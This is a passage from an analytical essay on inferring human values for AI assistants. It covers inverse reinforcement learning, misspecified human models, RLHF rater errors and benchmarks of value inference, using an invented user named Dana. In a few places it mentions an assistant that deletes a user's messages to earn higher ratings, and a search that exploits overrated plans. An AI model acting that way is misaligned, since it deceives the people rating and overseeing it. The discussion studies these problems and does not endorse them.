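
Adding one program whose flaw she does notice is enough. Suppose she rates a working program 1 when she misses its flaw and −9 when she notices it. If the observer knows which flaw she missed, they can infer that working code adds 1 and a flaw subtracts 10, so the first program should also have received −9. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the return whenever the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the rater perceives in the examples. The rater can misjudge some examples, as long as the observer knows what she thought she saw. Lang and Forré support this with theory and small invented cases, without an experiment.

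The normative assumption here is that the rating that counts is the one the rater would give if she knew what had happened. This is easier to accept than the normative assumption in the case of temptation, and few people would dispute it about a deleted message. Researchers can also partly test the factual assumption by asking raters what they think the system did and comparing their answers with its records. But these statements can be unreliable too, since a rater who skimmed the code may not want to admit it.

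### Treating the decision to return as the considered one

Some models divide a person into an impulsive self and a considered self, and assume that each controls different choices. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply this to social media. The considered self decides whether to open the app. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one even if the considered self has had enough.

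Suppose each item is worth v to the considered self while its interest lasts, and the time spent on any item costs W. On average,

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items Dana wants, and the second covers those she sees after the point where she would rather have stopped. We can compare two feeds with v = 3 and W = 1.

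| | Feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0 | Feed with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Items she wants | 10 | 5 |
| Items after she wants to stop | 0 | 5 |
| Total per visit | 10 | 10 |
| Value of a visit | 2 × 10 = 20 | 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 |

A platform that records only how long she stays can't distinguish these feeds. If it makes the second feed steadily more compulsive, her visits will lengthen from 10 items to 15 while their value falls to 0. Beyond that point she will stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this pattern looks puzzling in the platform's data, because engagement rises steadily until the user quits.

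In this model, Dana's return to the app, unlike her time on it, shows that she expects the visit to be worth more than what she gives up for it. But it doesn't show how much more, because she would return to both feeds in the table even though one is worth four times as much to her as the other.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys to fill this gap. If Dana says she wanted to see 5 items and the platform knows she saw 10, it can calculate that p is 5/6. The platform can also ask how satisfied users were after visits of different lengths. If, among long visits, satisfaction falls with length, then under the model the feed is probably keeping people after they have lost interest. These methods rely on stated preferences, so they work only if people can report what they wanted without exaggerating their restraint.

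Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make the normative assumption that the considered self's preferences are the person's actual ones. They also assume that this self decides whether to visit and correctly anticipates how long the impulsive self will stay. This second assumption is doubtful for anyone who opens an app out of habit. If Dana picked up her phone only to check the time, she never made a considered decision to visit, so her return is no better evidence of her values than the scrolling that followed.

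A platform could test this by logging a randomly chosen group of users out every night, so that opening the app takes deliberate effort. If their visits drop sharply, many of the earlier ones were probably impulsive. But people may have wanted some of the lost visits, just not enough to type in a password.

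## What follows when the assumptions are false or leave several answers open?

A false model of human behavior can make an assistant more confident of a wrong answer as it collects more data. Dana is present-biased. When she plans ahead, she values reading at 10 and scrolling at 6, but she scrolls on 69% of evenings because, when evening comes, tomorrow's benefits count for only 0.4 of their weight. Suppose her assistant assumes Boltzmann rationality with a β of 1. It considers two possibilities, that scrolling is worth 0.8 more to her than reading or 0.8 less, and starts with even odds. Each evening of scrolling multiplies the odds that she prefers scrolling by exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2, and each evening of reading divides them by the same number. The odds reach about 25 to 1 if she scrolls on seven of the first ten evenings, and about 15,000 to 1 if she scrolls on 21 of the first 30.

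The assistant sees no sign of its mistake, because it observes the 69% scrolling that its model predicts. Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which this kind of false confidence eventually disappears, but perhaps too late.

Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it causes her 1 unit of tedium, finishing it brings a reward, and finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would write it on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day. One algorithm assumed that she was rational apart from random noise, and after six days of delay it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the tedium. Another algorithm, which allowed for the kind of discounting that produces temptation, never assigned this a high probability. When Alice wrote the paper, the first algorithm's estimate returned almost to its starting value, because it now attributed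 all her choices to noise. An assistant that acted on the estimate on day seven might already have cancelled the task.

Choosing the model that best predicts behavior can still give the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model on which this person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. It would be chosen over a model that includes the true goal but mispredicts two days for some other reason, because that model is right on only 98%.

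Mistakes about what a person could have done are also dangerous. Suppose Dana's only book was at her office on half of the evenings. She read on 30% of all evenings, which is 60% of the evenings when she had the book. Boltzmann's formula then gives reading a higher value than scrolling by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. An assistant that thinks she always had the book would instead give scrolling the higher value, by 0.85. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

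### Which errors are tolerable?

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the reward function a system learns and the true one. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. An error in the model is tolerable if the distance always stays below a chosen limit.

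Boltzmann rationality provably tolerates any error in β. If Dana's β is 2 and the assistant assumes 1, it will think all her preferences are twice as strong as they are, but it will still rank every policy correctly. More generally, the model tolerates a departure from its assumptions exactly when the person acts as the model predicts someone with nearly the same ranking of policies would act.

By contrast, when the discount factor γ is wrong, Skalse and Abate prove that no limit below 0.5 is safe, however small the error. This is because of the shaping ambiguity, which lets reward move between evenings without changing behaviour. If the assistant assumes that γ is 0.9, it can't distinguish two reward functions when the second adds 900 to the reward for starting a film tonight and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for finishing it tomorrow, since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. But if Dana's γ is 0.89,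 tomorrow's loss counts for only 890. The second function then makes the film worth 10 more than the first does, enough to reverse any preference for scrolling smaller than 10.

The same happens if the assistant is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where trying to move right takes it straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The average reward for trying to move right is 1 if every result earns 1, and also if going straight right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. The agent would behave the same way on the slippery grid under either reward, but on a grid that isn't slippery, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

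These results concern the worst case, and the error in the discount example does much harm only when rewards are very large. The harm is the error in γ multiplied by the amount of reward moved, here 0.01 × 1,000. If every reward lay between −10 and 10, the assistant could move at most 20 from one evening to the next, so it could reverse only preferences smaller than 0.2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that this works only if the true reward function satisfies the restriction.

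Their third negative result is that people with opposite preferences can also behave almost identically. If scrolling is worth 0.02 more to Dana than reading, she scrolls on 50.5% of evenings, and if reading is worth 0.02 more, she scrolls on 49.5%. An error of one evening in a hundred in the human model can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about which she prefers.

### How small errors can be both harmless and disastrous

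In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reach a more hopeful conclusion. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They also prove that a very small error in the model can cause a large error in the rewards if it is deliberately chosen to do so. They report that experiments with simulated and human behaviour support their theory.

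One condition is that a single reward function fits best. The other, called strong log-concavity, is that the fit worsens quickly as the rewards move away from that best one. Dana's case shows why the second condition matters. If the assistant predicts a scrolling rate of 71% instead of the correct 70%, its estimate of the gap in value changes by only about 0.05. But suppose the assistant is estimating how much she dislikes doing her tax return, which she would normally do on one evening in 10,000. If a reminder from the tax office raises this to one in 1,000, and the human model leaves out the reminder, the estimated gap falls by 2.3, even though her behaviour has changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Very different rewards predict almost the same behaviour when choices are this rare, so an adversary trying to mislead the assistant would concentrate the error on rare choices.

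The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards, so mistaking a gap of 0.02 for a gap of −0.02 is a small error. Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible error because it reverses the ranking. Hong and colleagues' measure seems more sensible for one evening, since Dana loses only 0.02. But rewards have no natural unit, so 0.02 is small only in comparison with something else she cares about. Skalse and Abate also object that a single best reward function rarely exists and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds.

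Even where the favourable result applies, a large error in the human model can produce a large error in the rewards. Present bias provides an example. If the assistant ignores it, the assistant will estimate that reading is better than scrolling by

(2 + 8b) − 6 = 8b − 4

The correct answer by Dana's plans is 4, so the error is 8 × (1 − b), which is proportional to how far b is from 1. When b is 0.9, the estimate is 3.2 and the assistant gives the right advice. When b is below 0.5, the estimate is negative and the advice is wrong. At 0.4, the value used for Dana, the estimate is −0.8.

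### Changing the person to fit the model

Researchers can also leave the human model as it is and try to make people behave more like it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple driving game. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these rewards, then showed them pairs of short paths and asked them to choose one from each pair.

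People might choose between paths in at least two ways. They might compare the points earned on each path, as most RLHF methods assume, or compare regret, meaning how much worse each path is than the best possible driving. Suppose two paths each take three moves. The first collects two coins while driving away from the destination, and the second drives towards it. The first earns −1 and the second −3, so someone who compares points will choose the first. But the first also leaves the vehicle six squares further from the destination, which makes it 4 points worse overall, so someone who compares regret will choose the second.

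The researchers tried showing participants each path's points or regret, training them to calculate one of the two, and changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They compared each group with a control group, then fitted reward functions to the answers and checked how often those functions led to nearly perfect driving.

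| Intervention | Intended basis for answers | Did answers fit it better? | Did the fitted rewards lead to better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Points | Yes | No, worse |
| Train people | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then test them on a different game | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then test them on a different game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
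| Reword the question | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The groups who saw the numbers had about 40 people each, but the other groups had only nine or ten, and the last column is based on the researchers' reading of graphs. Showing the numbers is also impractical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the rewards that the method is supposed to learn. In another version that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one way of choosing significantly moved people towards another, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

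Conformity helps when it removes a misunderstanding about the question. Dana might say that scrolling had the better immediate outcome last night but that reading would have been the better decision. Both answers can be true, and an assistant that knows which question she was answering can use both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer, since winning a lottery is better than losing it even if buying the ticket was a mistake.

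But answers that fit the model better aren't necessarily truer. If a company trained its raters always to choose the longer of two responses, a human model that assumed people prefer longer responses would fit their choices perfectly. In the experiment, training people to compare points made their answers fit the model better, but the rewards inferred from those answers led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to an identifiability problem in the points model. They could detect the problem because they had chosen the true rewards themselves. Nobody could run the same check on Dana's evenings, and asking her about "better decision-making" might encourage her to give the more respectable-sounding answer.

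### Acting on every compatible reward function

An assistant that can't rely on a single human model can keep several and consider every reward function that fits the person's behavior under at least one of them. Suppose Dana's assistant has to decide what to do with her evening notifications, and it models her as either a Boltzmann chooser who prefers scrolling or a present-biased chooser who prefers reading.

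| Option | Value if she prefers scrolling | Value if she prefers reading | Largest possible loss | Average value if scrolling is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let them through | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Hold them until morning | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Deliver them together at half past nine | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick one compatible reward function arbitrarily and act as if it were true. In this example, the assistant would either let every notification through or hold them all, and its loss, measured as regret, could be 10. The paper proposes choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The assistant would then deliver the notifications together and lose at most 4.

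An assistant that averages over the possibilities needs to know how likely each one is. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that Dana prefers scrolling, it should let the notifications through, because that averages 8 and the cautious choice averages 6. It will choose differently from the cautious assistant whenever this probability is above 60% or below 40%. Lazzati and Metelli don't average because they assume that the data specify only which reward functions are possible. The assistant also can't correct the 80% by observing Dana's evenings, since both explanations fit them equally well.

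Worst-case choice doesn't require probabilities, but it gives great influence to the least plausible reward function included. Suppose we add one that assigns 0 to each of the first two options and −20 to delivering messages together, which Dana would hate. The largest possible loss from delivering them together is now 20, so the cautious assistant would prefer either of the other options. An assistant that averages over the reward functions and gives this one a 1% chance would still let the notifications through. If we include every conceivable reward function, no choice can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

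Leaving out a reward function can be just as harmful. If the assistant considered only Boltzmann rationality, it would drop the column in which Dana prefers reading. It would then let the notifications through and calculate a maximum loss of 0, although Dana would lose 10 if she was present-biased.

Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss, 4 in the original table, the "uninformativeness" of the data for a particular task. If a loss of 4 is too much, the designer needs more evidence or must accept a weaker guarantee. They also show that when a system has to output a reward function, the safest one may be incompatible with the data. For example, averaging Dana's two possible reward functions gives the three options rewards of 5, 5 and 6. This average implies that she is indifferent between scrolling and reading, which fits neither explanation, but it leads the assistant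 to the cautious choice.

### When should the assistant ask or defer?

The assistant could also ask Dana what she wants. If she always answered correctly, it could get a value of 10 in either case, which is 2 more than the 8 it expects without asking. It should therefore ask if interrupting her would reduce the value by less than 2. The cautious assistant would accept a reduction of up to 4, because asking would remove a possible loss of 4.

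Now suppose her answer is right only 75% of the time. If she says "scrolling", the assistant's probability that she prefers scrolling rises from 80% to 92%, and it lets the notifications through. If she says "reading", the probability falls to 57%, and it delivers them together. The assistant's expected value is then 8.1, so the question is worth only 0.1. To calculate the question's worth, the assistant also needs a human model that includes how often she answers correctly. If it knows only that she may be wrong, her answer rules out neither possibility.

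Deferring means letting Dana choose the setting herself. If she lets the notifications through on 70% of evenings, the average value is 7 if she prefers scrolling and 3 if she prefers reading. Deferring is then worse than delivering the messages together under the worst-case rule, and worse than letting them through under the average rule. But the table leaves out any value she places on making her own decisions. If that were worth an extra 4 to her in both cases, deferring would be best under either rule.

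### Questions that don't need the full answer

Sometimes every compatible reward function leads to the same conclusion. If a fourth option had a value of 3 whether Dana prefers scrolling or reading, the assistant could reject it without knowing which she prefers, because delivering the messages together is better in both cases.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses similar reasoning to predict AI systems. It assumes that a system maximises a known measure of success and understands the effects of its actions in its usual environment, but that observers don't know its internal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its developers want to know what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. Its past behaviour implies that it would rate the second treatment somewhere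 between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first, which narrows the possible range of −1 to 1. The narrower range still includes zero, so the developers can't rule out either treatment. They could rule one out if the whole range were above or below zero.

Economists often want to predict how people would respond to a change. They may be able to do this without knowing people's rewards, if every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) distinguishes predicting responses from learning rewards, and lists work on prediction, including a 2021 paper by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues on choices over time.

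We can check this with Dana's library app and a γ of 0.9. Her true rewards are 1 for scrolling, 0 for starting a novel and 2 for each later evening absorbed in novels. The altered rewards, which differ only by shaping, are 1, 9 and 1. She starts a novel on 69% of evenings under both. Three changes have the following effects.

| Change | Evenings she starts a novel, true rewards | Evenings she starts a novel, altered rewards |
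|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to the reward for starting one | 79% | 79% |
| Double the reward for starting one (0 stays 0, and 9 becomes 18) | 69% | 85% |
| Lend only opening chapters | 27% | Nearly 100% |

Adding a known amount to both reward functions preserves the shaping relationship between them, so they still predict the same behaviour. Doubling the reward for first chapters breaks that relationship, because it leaves the true reward at 0 but raises the altered one from 9 to 18. A library that doesn't know which rewards are hers could therefore predict the effect of a bonus of known value, but not the effect of making first chapters twice as enjoyable.

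Predictions that hold for every reward function under one human model may still fail under another. For example, the Dana who scrolls on 69% of evenings might be offered a bonus worth 1 for reading. If she gets it the same evening, the Boltzmann model and the present-biased model both predict that she will read 55% of the time. If she gets it the next day, the Boltzmann model without discounting again predicts 55%, but the present-biased model predicts 40%, because the bonus counts for only 0.4 when she chooses. Comparing her choices under each bonus would help show which model describes her better.

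## Can what language models know about people supply the missing assumptions?

Dana's assistant can't learn from her evenings how likely it is that she prefers reading, but a language model might estimate it. People often write about their own mistakes and each other's. A diary entry may complain about an evening wasted on the phone, and an advice columnist may tell a reader that he doesn't really want his old job back. These are normative judgements, which behaviour alone doesn't provide. A model trained on many of them may have absorbed the assumptions people use to interpret one another, as in Armstrong's optimistic scenario.

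The language model would then supply a prior, the probabilities an observer gives to different explanations before seeing any evidence about the person. The prior can determine what the assistant does. An 80% chance that Dana prefers scrolling led the assistant to let her notifications through. If a model trained on stories of regretted evenings puts the chance at 25%, the assistant should hold them until morning, which has an average value of 7.5, compared with 6 for delivering them together and 2.5 for letting them through.

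A prior learned from text has one clear advantage over a preference for simple explanations. Simplicity fails partly because reversing the signs of someone's values and planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. A language model should give the reversed explanation a very low probability, because hardly anyone writes about people who try every evening to do what they value least. Language models also seem to encode useful information about people in general, since the agent given no information about a participant in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment still predicted 65% of choices.

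### Inferring values from other values

General knowledge about people would be especially useful if their values fit together in predictable ways. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that they do. De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about many things their behaviour never reveals. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run away from one. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem. It becomes harder as AI systems become more capable, because a system that can affect more outcomes has to predict how people value more of them.

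His solution relies on the fact that people value many things for what they lead to. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values staying healthy. In his formal model, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + sum over other outcomes x of Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o in itself. Impact is the difference that o makes to the person's prospects for x, and the simple version he gives can be rearranged as

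Impact(o, x) = (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x if o happens) − P(x if o doesn't happen))

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

His example is a woman named Miriam who gets a flu shot. To add some numbers, suppose that avoiding flu is worth 100 to her and that she thinks the shot raises her chance of avoiding it from 80% to 95%. The impact is 100 × 0.15 = 15. If the shot itself is worth −3 because it hurts, its total value is 12, so she gets it. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would not get it.

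An observer who knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes needles can also work backwards from her decision to get the shot, and infer that avoiding flu is worth more than 3/0.15 = 20 to her. The observer can then predict that she will keep away from a coughing colleague, even without having seen her do so. Someone using IRL carelessly might instead assign a reward of 12 to having had the shot, an error that is a version of the shaping ambiguity. This reward explains her visit to the clinic equally well, but it doesn't predict that she will avoid the colleague, and it wrongly predicts that she would get the shot even if she were immune.

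The formula could help with Dana too. Suppose reading is worth 2 to her in itself and scrolling 6. If being rested tomorrow is worth 16 to her, and she thinks reading makes that 50 percentage points more likely, reading gains 8, for a total of 10, and is worth more than scrolling. The assistant could work this out without counting any evenings. But suppose keeping up with friends is also worth 10 to her, and she thinks scrolling makes that 50 points more likely. Scrolling then gains 5, for a total of 11, and is worth more than reading. So the assistant still has to know what Dana values most basically and how much, and assume that she combines these values consistently.

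A language model might supply typical basic values and the links between them, such as the fact that late-night scrolling tends to leave people tired. De Font-Reaulx himself proposes explicit networks of causes and effects. He doubts that the kind of statistical prediction Spotify uses to recommend music can handle unprecedented outcomes. He also leaves open what an AI system should do for someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is harmless. The formula gives one value for smoking if we use the smoker's beliefs and another if we use the true risks, and choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

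### Does a model pick the value or the surface feature?

In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues tested which of two explanations a language model picks when both fit a person's choices equally well. Dana's choices illustrate their design.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Dana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Science, on paper | Comedy, on a screen | Option 1 every time |
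| Test question | Science, on a screen | Comedy, on paper | For the model to predict |

Dana may have chosen science on paper because she values learning or because she likes paper. The training examples fit both explanations, but in the test a model has to follow one or the other.

The benchmark uses invented users who choose between AI agents for tasks in areas such as law and healthcare. The values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as not harming others, and five values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed candidate pairs, and the researchers used crowdworkers' ratings to select those that seemed shallow rather than moral.

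Ashkinaze and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 12,000 questions each about what a user would choose. In one trial, the user always picks a legal agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and rarely interrupts. The model then has to predict whether the user would be more likely to choose an agent that avoids harm but rarely interrupts or one that corrects errors and gives frequent updates. The researchers counted how often each model's prediction followed the user's value, in this case avoiding harm, rather than the preference for frequent updates.

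On average, the models did so 30% of the time. The rate ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. The rate also varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition.

The number of training examples made almost no difference. The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Bayes' rule predicts this, because each example is equally likely under both explanations and so leaves their odds unchanged. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the models' priors, which usually favoured the surface feature in this setting.

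The researchers also tried changing the instructions on a smaller set of questions.

| Instruction to the model | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| Predict the user's choice | 30% |
| Write a 50-word rationale, then predict | 25% |
| Go by the user's underlying values, not their shallow preferences | 33% |

Ashkinaze and colleagues are unsure why the rates were low, but they suspect that models struggle to infer the value behind a pattern of choices. When the researchers stated which value a user preferred, models picked the matching option 95% of the time and human participants 91%. So the models could recognise which option fit a stated value, but they rarely used values to explain choices on their own.

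The models may also have answered a different question. They were asked what the user would choose, and someone who values avoiding harm might still pick an app because it interrupts less. The researchers acknowledge that deep values don't always guide choices. But telling the models to go by underlying values should have removed this ambiguity, and it raised the rate by only 3 percentage points. A user who always wants frequent updates may also value being kept informed. A model that goes by the updates would then be going by a value, although the benchmark counts it as wrong. The scoring thus depends on its own normative assumption, taken from the crowdworkers' ratings.

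None of the paper's three validation experiments asked people to infer the value from the choices alone, so we don't know whether people would do better. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that the perfect match between values and surface features is a worst case. In ordinary life Dana would sometimes watch a science video on her phone, and a model would learn more from a few such evenings than from 40 that fit both explanations. The newest models they tested date from April 2025, so we can't take the 30% as a measure of current systems.

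### Is predicting human judgement enough?

The benchmark concerns one person's values, but some optimism about language models rests on their grasp of what people value in general. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 made one part of alignment look easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had illustrated the difficulty in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with the example of someone who wishes for their mother, trapped in a building, to be far from its centre. The wish doesn't specify that she should survive, so a genie could grant it by throwing her out. Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally follows the intention behind an instruction and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

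Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to providing a function that people can use to evaluate how good or bad an outcome is, with judgement approaching that of an average person. He considers this more useful than understanding alone, because a system could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. When he restated his view a year later, he put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean, so older fears about machines pursuing a badly worded goal to the letter don't fit them well.

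Some evidence supports the claim about judgement. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, gave language models a series of moral choices and found that they tend to agree with people in clear cases. In ambiguous cases most models were uncertain, but a few large proprietary ones shared clear preferences. Dana's evening is ambiguous, unlike rescuing a mother safely, and agreement among several models about it would be weak evidence because they may share a bias.

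Yudkowsky replies that knowing a value is different from adopting it. In a note added later to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he denies ever claiming that superintelligent machines would find human values hard to predict. He writes that the complexity matters because of what such a machine would have to want. Barnett quotes a similar view from Nate Soares, also of MIRI, who thought that an AI could learn about values by reading Wikipedia and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett accepts this distinction, so the reply doesn't refute him, but it does mean that a system's success at predicting moral judgements is no evidence that it will act on them.

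A system's own motives matter less for working out what Dana wants, because an assistant with no wish to help her could still be right about her preferences. But its ratings have to remain accurate when another system searches for the plan with the highest rating. Suppose the ratings badly overestimate one plan in 1,000. Someone who asks about ten plans has only about a 1% chance of encountering an overrated one. A system that compares a million plans will encounter about 1,000, and it may well choose one of them because overrated plans tend to score highest.

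A second objection is that predicted approval reproduces the errors of the people who approve. A model that perfectly predicted how Dana rates her inbox would favour deleting her messages, just as standard RLHF does. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement, and his view is reasonable for cases like the rescue. But matching a person's judgements can't be the standard if the aim is to find out which of them are mistaken.

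A designer could instead ask the model how Dana would rate an evening if she knew that her assistant had deleted a message. Many people have written about discovering that someone misled them, so the model's training texts include relevant material. In this case the designer has specified the correction. A question such as "what would she choose if nothing tempted her?" doesn't specify what counts as a temptation, so the model's answer will depend on how the people who wrote its training texts use the word.

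### What a prior from text inherits

Text consists largely of statements, so a designer who uses it to learn which choices are mistakes is trusting people's written judgements to be mostly right. For Dana's evenings, those judgements may be biased towards reading, because people who write books and essays probably like reading more than most people do, and they wrote much of what a language model learns about its merits.

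The same bias can also affect both the prior and the evidence. Suppose half of all people prefer reading and say so. The other half prefer scrolling, but half of them claim to prefer reading because it sounds better. Then 75% of people say they prefer reading, and a model that takes their writing at face value will use 75% as its prior. Now Dana says that she wants to read. Even if her assistant knows exactly how often people who prefer scrolling say this, it will calculate the probability that she prefers reading as

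0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 86%

With the correct prior of 50%, the answer would be

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

The assistant has allowed for exaggeration in Dana's answer but not in the writing behind its prior. If it knew that the 75% came from statements with the same bias, it could correct that figure too. But measuring how much people exaggerate requires comparing their statements with other evidence of their preferences, such as private choices, and interpreting those choices requires a human model.

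## How does learning values differ from learning facts?

Suppose three doctors read scans for signs of a tumour. A hospital estimates from how often they agree that they are right about 90%, 80% and 70% of patients. In fact, all three are reacting to a shadow that scar tissue can also produce. Their labels match the shadow 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but the shadow matches the disease in only 60% of patients. If these mismatches are independent, the best doctor is right about

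0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

of patients. More scans would not expose the error, because the doctors would go on agreeing just as often. Biopsies would. After 100 of them, the hospital would find that its best doctor had been right about 58 times instead of 90.

Dana's statement, her choice and her rating the next morning can all mislead in the same way if all three depend on her mood. Her assistant could collect a fourth signal, but someone would have to explain why to trust it over the other three. Doctors don't have to justify a biopsy this way, because they agreed beforehand that having the disease means having abnormal cells, and a biopsy examines the cells. A biopsy can still go wrong if the needle misses the tumour, but doctors can repeat it or wait to see whether the tumour grows.

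### Regret, satisfaction and reflection as tests

Regret could serve as Dana's biopsy, a check on what she values, but it is imperfect evidence. When she wakes up and wishes she had read instead of scrolling, she knows how the evening went, which she didn't know when she picked up the phone. But people also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly, such as starting a well-reviewed novel that proves dull. Asking in the morning also favours activities whose benefits come later, because Dana still feels the tiredness scrolling caused after its pleasure has ended.

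Satisfaction is the right test of what a person values if a good life is one that feels good to the person living it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that reports of satisfaction depend on context much as choices do. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. People may also reject what satisfies them. A commenter on *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* imagines a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody, but doesn't want to hurt people and avoids it. By that test, hurting people would be one of his values.

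Reflective endorsement is the approval Dana would give after thinking something over with the relevant facts. It is attractive because its authority comes from her own standards. But someone has to decide how long she should think, whose arguments she should hear and in what order. She might endorse different ways of spending her evenings after a month with novelists than after a month with far-flung friends. Usually nobody can carry out this process, so an assistant has to estimate its result from the same fallible signals the process was supposed to check.

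The three tests agree on most questions. For example, Dana would regret being hit by a bus, would not enjoy it and would not endorse it on reflection. This agreement gives some reason to think the tests measure something in common. They disagree on questions like how she should spend her evenings, and choosing between them then requires a normative assumption.

### What a new observation can settle

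Two doctors who disagree about whether a shadow is a tumour or a scar can usually find an observation on which their theories differ. For example, a tumour will probably grow over six months, and a scar won't. Dana's case is different because two explanations with different reward functions and planners can predict the same behaviour, however long we observe it.

Factual errors also tend to hinder whoever makes them. A surgeon who wants patients to live but mistakes tumours for scars will see patients die. But an assistant that is wrong about Dana's values may succeed at everything it tries to do. Suppose she values an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of scrolling at 6, and the assistant is right about scrolling but thinks she values reading at 2. It arranges ten evenings of scrolling and records a total of 60, the highest it thinks possible. Ten evenings of reading would have given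 her 100. The assistant's predictions of her behaviour may all have come true, and it can't detect the missing 40 from its records.

This is only a tendency, since a false belief about a distant star may never inconvenience anyone, and Dana may complain or delete the assistant. But the assistant has to interpret her complaint using the same model of humans that caused its mistake. If it aims to give her whatever she really values, the mistake defeats that aim, but the assistant may never find out.

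### From "is" to "ought"

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that factual premises alone can't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, Dana scrolls on 70% of evenings and says she wants to read, but neither fact entails that her assistant ought to hold her notifications. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "the assistant ought to go by what she says", and more data about her evenings or her statements can't provide it.

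Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's point to AI training. Someone who picks one response over another may be acting on a deep ethical commitment or a whim, conforming to what others think, misunderstanding the options, or trying to steer what the system does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri concludes that more behavioural data would never resolve the ambiguity. Spizzirri also argues that using the data to estimate the person's utility function (a single scale on which every outcome has a value) only moves the gap between facts and values, because assuming that the person has such a function is itself a normative commitment.

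The argument treats two separate questions as one. The first is why Dana made a choice, and more data can help answer it. Explaining her options and asking again will often show whether she misunderstood them, and asking next week can help distinguish a whim from a commitment, since a whim will probably have passed. The second is whether an assistant ought to act on her whims, and here Hume's point holds.

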